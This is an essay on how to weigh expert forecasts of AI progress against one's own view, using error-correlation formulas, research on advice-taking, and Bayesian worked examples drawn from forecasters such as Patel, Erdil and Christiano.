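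The changes between early 2025 and April 2026 therefore look like neither overreaction nor slow learning. The November change probably includes some slow learning, since so much of the evidence was already public, but it is too early to tell whether it was also an overreaction. If human researchers are still indispensable at the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence of overreaction, because forecasters who give an event slightly more than a 50% chance should expect to be wrong almost half the time. Many people will still say the November change was an overreaction.

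## How much weight should an expert get against one's own earlier view?

When the AI Futures Project's forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, many of their readers already had their own dates. Suppose a listener had expected AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2040, and a forecaster they respect now says 2030. Adopting either date outright would ignore what the other person knows. If the listener has some idea of how large each person's errors usually are and how closely those errors are related, they can use a formula to find the best date to adopt.

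### The best weight

Let s be the typical size of the listener's own errors, e the typical size of the expert's, and r the correlation between them. If the listener gives the expert's estimate a weight of w and keeps 1 − w for their own, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)² s² + w² e² + 2w(1 − w) r s e

This assumes that neither person is usually too early or usually too late. The weight that makes the error smallest is

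w = (s² − r s e) / (s² + e² − 2 r s e)

Suppose the listener is typically wrong by 10 years and the expert by 6, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then r s e is 18, and the expert's estimate gets a weight of (100 − 18) / (100 + 36 − 36), or 82%. The listener should move about eight of the ten years toward the expert's estimate, to roughly 2032.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the expert | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error with equal weights |
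|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.3 | 82% | 5.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.6 | 100% | 6.0 years | 7.2 years |

At a correlation of 0.6, the listener should adopt the expert's date. This is true whenever r equals e/s, because the listener's error is then the expert's error plus the listener's own extra mistakes. The listener's view adds nothing to the expert's, which is the situation defenders of preemption have in mind.

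At higher correlations, the formula gives the expert's view a weight above 100%. With r at 0.8 the weight is 130%, and the listener should move past the expert's date to 2027. The two people then tend to err in the same direction, the listener by more, so a listener whose date is later than the expert's has some reason to think both dates are too late. Hardly anyone can estimate a correlation well enough to rely on this, so it is safer to stop at the expert's date.

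The correlation between the listener's errors and the expert's depends on where the listener's opinion came from. Somebody who formed a view of AI by reading the expert's blog shares most of the expert's errors and should defer almost completely. A nurse who has spent two years watching a hospital try to use AI may be a worse forecaster overall but makes different mistakes, so the nurse's own view deserves some weight.

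If you and the expert are equally accurate, the best weight for each view is 50%, however strongly your errors are correlated, as long as they are not identical. *Context of advice* states the general rule that an adviser at least as good as you deserves at least as much weight as you give yourself.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Listeners rarely have the numbers the formula requires. Suppose the listener's typical error is really 10 years, the expert's is 8, and the errors are unrelated. The best weight on the expert is then 61%, which gives a typical error of 6.2 years, compared with 6.4 for equal weights. Ignoring the difference in accuracy adds very little error because the error changes slowly near the best weight.

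Suppose the listener tries to work out the weight from three past forecasts by each person. With so few, luck can easily make the worse forecaster look much better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these weights give a typical error of about 7 years, which is worse than equal weights. The listener would need about 18 past forecasts from each person for the calculated weights to do as well as equal ones, and almost nobody has that many resolved forecasts about AI.

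Equal weights work badly when one person is far more accurate than the other. If the expert's typical error were 3 years instead of 8, equal weights would give an error of 5.2 years, while the best weighting, with 92% on the expert's view, would give 2.9. A listener who has never studied a subject should not give their own view the same weight as that of someone who has studied it for decades and has often been right.

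People often choose between averaging two estimates and picking the one they think is better. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared these strategies across many situations and were surprised to find that averaging was more effective. Picking works only if you can tell who is more accurate.

### What people do with advice

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. Psychologists define the weight of advice as the participant's shift toward the adviser's estimate divided by the initial gap between the two estimates. Someone who first says 400 km, hears 500 km and settles on 430 km has given the advice a weight of 0.3. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, the average weight was about 0.3 in early experiments, including those of Ilan Yaniv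 and Eli Kleinberger.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found that they gave advice an average weight of 39%. How the experimenters described the adviser mattered most. People gave a weight of 48% to advisers who sounded good, 37% to those described neutrally and 32% to those who sounded poor. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

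The true weights may be lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies showing little use of advice had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the 48% to 41%. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as zero instead of a negative number, which raises the average.

When the experimenters described the adviser neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the adviser's answer on questions with a definite answer and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as forecasts of share prices. Questions about the future of AI are also uncertain, so people may be more willing to follow a stranger's advice about AI than about the distance between two cities.

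If seven people ignore advice and three adopt it completely, the average weight on the advice is 0.3, even though nobody moved 30% of the way. Soll and Larrick pointed out that such an average doesn't show what people typically do. A newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, separates ignoring advice, compromising and fully adopting it in more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

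In the example with errors of 10 and 6 years and a correlation of 0.3, a listener who gave the expert the average weight of 39% would have a typical error of 7.2 years, and even a weight of 48% would only reduce it to 6.7. Copying the expert outright would give 6.0, so a typical listener who tried to balance the two views would do worse than one who simply adopted the expert's.

### When is it a mistake to discount advice?

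*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* cites Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation that people discount advice because they can see the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. This doesn't justify the discounting, because a competent adviser has reasons whether or not the listener can see them, and the adviser's record already reflects how good those reasons tend to be.

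People can combine two estimates sensibly when neither is their own. In an experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they had received the same feedback about accuracy in both cases. Yaniv (2012) likewise suggests that already having an opinion biases how people weigh the opinions of others.

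People may give advice too little weight even when they know how accurate the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged which way it was drifting. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence before making a final decision. The researchers calculated the best possible final answer on each trial from everything the participant could know. People adjusted to different advisers, which generally helped them, but they gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence. They still did so in a second experiment, in which the researchers told them how accurate both they and the adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy with the better advisers.

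A listener could write down both estimates as if they came from two strangers, then decide how much weight a third person should give each. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel propose the more drastic step of waiting to form an opinion until one has seen other people's. That might make the listener more accurate, but it would leave them with no view of their own to contribute.

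Discounting advice makes more sense outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants in these experiments also live in a world where trusting too easily can be very harmful. An adviser may be dishonest or may be answering a slightly different question, and the listener may have only a second-hand summary. Suppose the expert's errors are typically 6 years, but a careless newspaper report adds an unrelated error of 8 years. The combined error is √(36 + 64), or 10 years, which is as large as the listener's own error, so the best weight for the reported view falls to 50%. Reading the expert's original words would remove the extra error.

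It is a mistake to discount an honest adviser whose meaning is clear and who is at least as accurate as you are. This holds even if your own reasons feel more convincing, since the adviser feels the same way about theirs.

### Did the earlier forecast already allow for this?

A listener who has already thought carefully about what might happen can reasonably change their mind less than the headlines suggest. Suppose they think two views of AI are equally likely. Under one, AI has a 60% chance each year of solving a problem that most specialists expected to last another decade, and under the other it has a 30% chance. Their forecast for any year is then 45%.

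If AI solves such a problem this year, the probability of the first view rises to 67% and the forecast for next year rises to 50%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 41%. The event may be front-page news, but the listener already thought it could easily happen. Any plan that makes sense at 50% probably made sense at 45%, so a listener who suddenly wants a completely different plan should ask why they didn't want it before.

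The same event should have a large effect on someone who had almost ruled it out. If the second view had given such a solution only a 1% chance a year, the forecast would rise from about 31% to 59%. A listener should also change their forecast more if the event reveals something neither view included, such as a new method that works on many other problems.

Only people who made the forecast beforehand can use this defence. After a shock, anyone can say they had expected something like it, and hindsight bias makes this easier for them to believe. An event that should change few beliefs can still be a good time to act, because other people are paying attention and may be willing to act together.

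### Tests that people fail and then redefine

Holding on to an earlier view becomes stubbornness when a person names a test, sees AI pass it, and then decides that the test never mattered. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists such moments in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). In 2023 people remarked that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they said that models could barely solve problems from school competitions. In 2025 AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When AI began solving open problems left by Erdős, people suggested that nobody had seriously tried them or that the solutions were already in print, and AI then solved a Millennium problem.

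Each objection was reasonable when people made it, and some were correct. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, now says there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. People who always thought that asking questions was the important part of mathematics are not redefining the test when they make this objection. But anyone who used to say that AI would never prove a great theorem was wrong, and should admit that before making a new argument.

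Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can really reason. They give AI a 50% chance of winning Olympiad gold by a certain date if it can reason, and a 5% chance if it can't. If AI wins gold by then, the Bayes factor is 10 and the sceptic should raise the 20% to 71%. If the sceptic instead decides after the win that Olympiad problems don't require reasoning, and that gold was 50% likely either way, the Bayes factor is 1 and they stay at 20%.

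The sceptic may be right about the problems, but could have allowed for this in advance. If they had thought there was an even chance that the test was easier than it looked, they would have put the probability of gold without reasoning at 27.5%. The factor would then be 1.8, and they would move to 31%. A sceptic who discovers the flaw only after AI has passed has also learned that they are poor at designing tests, so their next test deserves less trust.

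### A commitment made in advance

In late 2021, Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They disagreed about whether AI progress would be smooth or come in sudden jumps, which is hard to test directly. By giving probabilities for one event, they settled beforehand how much its outcome would count as evidence.

Assuming Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16%, someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right about progress should have moved to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky's view when AI reached gold. If AI had failed, they should have moved to 48%. Success was much stronger evidence than failure would have been because both men had thought success unlikely.

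Given the commitment, it would be unreasonable for Christiano to say that the result has no bearing on the disagreement, or for Yudkowsky to say that it proves him right.

Christiano's views have since changed much more than this one result could justify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of there being, within a year, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, unless somebody slows progress down. A listener who remembers that Christiano expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did may find this estimate more striking coming from Christiano, just as a sceptic's praise can be worth more than an enthusiast's.

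### Patel and Erdil

Patel publicly changed their mind about AI timelines and explained why. In 2025 Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the notes for an episode of the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030.

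Patel's evidence came partly from METR's report on Anthropic and partly from the companies. OpenAI had said that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But Patel's main argument was an analogy with mathematics, where AI had become extremely good at well-defined problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields. Solving such problems gives mathematicians only part of what they need, because they also want new concepts and theories. AI companies, however, mostly want to know which methods make models better, and they can measure that. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which a researcher friend thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

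Patel's essay should move a listener less than the size of Patel's change of view suggests. Patel is an interviewer rather than an AI researcher, and a listener who has already taken METR's report into account should not count it again because it also persuaded Patel. The essay adds an argument about mathematics, which the listener can judge separately. That argument has the same weak point as Yudkowsky's similar claim about the Riemann proof, which is that results in AI research are harder to check than proofs.

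Patel also kept one earlier belief. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day says they see nothing like what Patel describes. Patel replies that for a year and a half he has been one of the main people arguing that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and that he still thinks a model like GPT-6 can't automate all office work. A listener who copied only the headline date would miss that he still holds this view.

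Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about what happens when AI does the research but computing power stays fixed. Kokotajlo thinks better AI would probably use the same computers so much more effectively that progress would accelerate a great deal. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. The events of autumn 2026 don't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic's computing power was not fixed while METR measured its progress. Erdil is therefore not redefining a test that AI has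 passed.

Erdil's view has changed too. In 2025 Erdil appeared on a Patel podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. The move to 2040 seems to be in the same direction as Patel's, though a title is not a forecast and AGI may not mean the same as full automation. Erdil also made predictions that anyone will be able to check. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online game shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

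The gap between 20% and 50% is smaller than it may seem. The odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, so one piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to Kokotajlo's 50%. Both men agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. A listener with no strong view could reasonably use the average, 35%. But they shouldn't average Patel's 2030 with Erdil's 2040, because the first date is for AI that matches the best experts and the second is for full automation, which could take longer.

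### Should deference be a habit?

Epistemic modesty is the view that you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally well-informed person. Suppose two equally good map-readers have the same map, and one thinks the next village is 4 km away while the other thinks it is 6 km. A hiker who trusts them equally would say 5 km. Neither map-reader has a reason to say anything else, because an estimate isn't more accurate just because it's yours. If one is a better map-reader, the other should move most of the way to their estimate.

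A newcomer who thinks of a simple reason why all the experts are wrong should expect that the experts have already heard it and know something the newcomer doesn't. The experts' poor track record isn't enough to justify favoring the newcomer's view either, unless the newcomer has a better one.

Modest people still have to use their own judgement to decide whom to defer to. In 2025, for example, mathematicians and the heads of AI companies gave opposite answers about the Millennium problems. Few philosophers accept the strong form of modesty, so someone who holds it should perhaps defer to them and be less modest.

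The number of experts also matters less when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, the average of a hundred experts' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent ones. A listener who is as accurate as each expert, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, should give their own view a weight of about 23%, compared with 1% if the experts' errors were independent of each other. If the listener's typical error is twice as large as an expert's, the 23% falls to about 7%.

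On the other side, some people who work on AI safety argue that superforecasters' opinions about AI should hardly change anyone's view. They think it makes sense to defer to people with a good record on the exact subject, or to those in a field like mathematics, where mistakes come to light and people who make many of them don't last. Superforecasters did badly at predicting AI benchmark results, and their critics say that some have never engaged with the main arguments about advanced AI. One reply is that predicting the effects of AI also requires knowledge of business, law and politics, and nobody has a proven record in all of these. A lack of experts is a reason to trust everyone less, including yourself.

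Another argument for forming a view is that someone who adopts an expert's forecast, such as 2032, without understanding the reasons for it can't tell which news should change it and must wait for the expert to revise it. Knowing the reasons makes it possible to see whether a new result affects them. It may be enough to know which two or three assumptions matter most and how the date would change if they were wrong, without building a complete model of AI progress.

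Deference can also harm a group even when it helps each member. A comment on the forum post *in defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation of people guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each person combines their own estimate with the average of the guesses so far, and the more they defer to that average, the more slowly it approaches the cow's true weight. If each guess is 80% the earlier average and 20% the person's own estimate, the first person's guess makes up 43% of the average of 100 guesses. That average is only about as accurate as the average of five independent guesses.

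The best compromise is to keep two numbers. Your independent impression is what you would believe from your own reasoning, and your overall belief also takes other people's views into account. If 100 people each announce a guess based only on what they saw, the average has a tenth of the error of a single guess, and everyone can use it. For an AI forecast, you could tell others "my own impression is 2045, but I plan for 2033". They can then count the first number as evidence without counting the experts twice.

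One's own view is hard to separate from other people's. Someone who has spent years talking to the same people may no longer know which of their beliefs are their own. Writing down an impression before reading what others think helps, but it also creates a prior opinion, which people tend to overweight. Weighting that opinion and the expert's as if both came from strangers should reduce this problem.

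### From an announcement to a probability

Suppose an AI company announces in 2027 that its model has designed a catalyst twice as effective as any known one. A well-known chemist calls the result astonishing. A student considering a career in chemistry wants to know whether AI will design most new catalysts by the end of 2030. Before the announcement, the student had written down a probability of 20%.

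The student asks how likely such a result was by now. They think the chance was 30% if the claim about 2030 is true. If it is false, they guess 16%, but they can't judge how hard the task was. They ask the astonished chemist, who puts the chance in that second case at 4%. The student found this chemist through a news feed, which favours strong reactions, so they also ask two chemists they had chosen before the announcement. Those two say 8% and 12%. All three chemists accept the 30%. With no record to show who judges best, the student uses the plain average of the four estimates for the second case, which is 10%.

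The student also thinks there was a 2% chance of a false announcement like this, whether or not the claim is true. The total chance of hearing the announcement was then 32% if the claim is true and 12% if it is false, which raises the student's probability for the claim from 20% to 40%. It would have risen to 31% using only the student's own guess of 16%, or to 57% using only the astonished chemist's 4%.

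A month later, an independent laboratory makes the catalyst and confirms that it works. This rules out a false announcement, so the student updates the original 20% using 30% and 10%, which gives 43%. If the laboratory had shown that the announcement was false, the student would have returned to 20%. Dozens of other people post online that they are amazed, but they are all reacting to the same catalyst, and the student has already asked specialists how surprising it was, so these posts don't change the estimate.

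| Stage | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | – | – | 20% |
| After the announcement | 32% | 12% | 40% |
| After the independent test | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| After hearing from the panel | – | – | 32% |

The last row comes from a panel of forecasters and chemists who answer the same question every few months. After the independent test, their median is 30%. The student's 43% and the panel's 30% both take the catalyst into account, so multiplying the odds would count it twice, and a weighted average is better. The student guesses that their own probabilities are typically off by 20 percentage points and the panel's by 12, with a correlation of 0.3 between the errors. These errors are in the same proportion as the 10 and 6 years in the first example, so the panel again gets 82% of the weight,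 and the weighted average is 32%.

If a friend asks for the student's own impression, the student says 43%, but they use 32% for planning. They had decided beforehand to choose another career only if the probability passed 50%, so they stay with chemistry. They also write down a 25% chance that AI will design a second catalyst this good within a year, so they can tell how surprised to be if it does.
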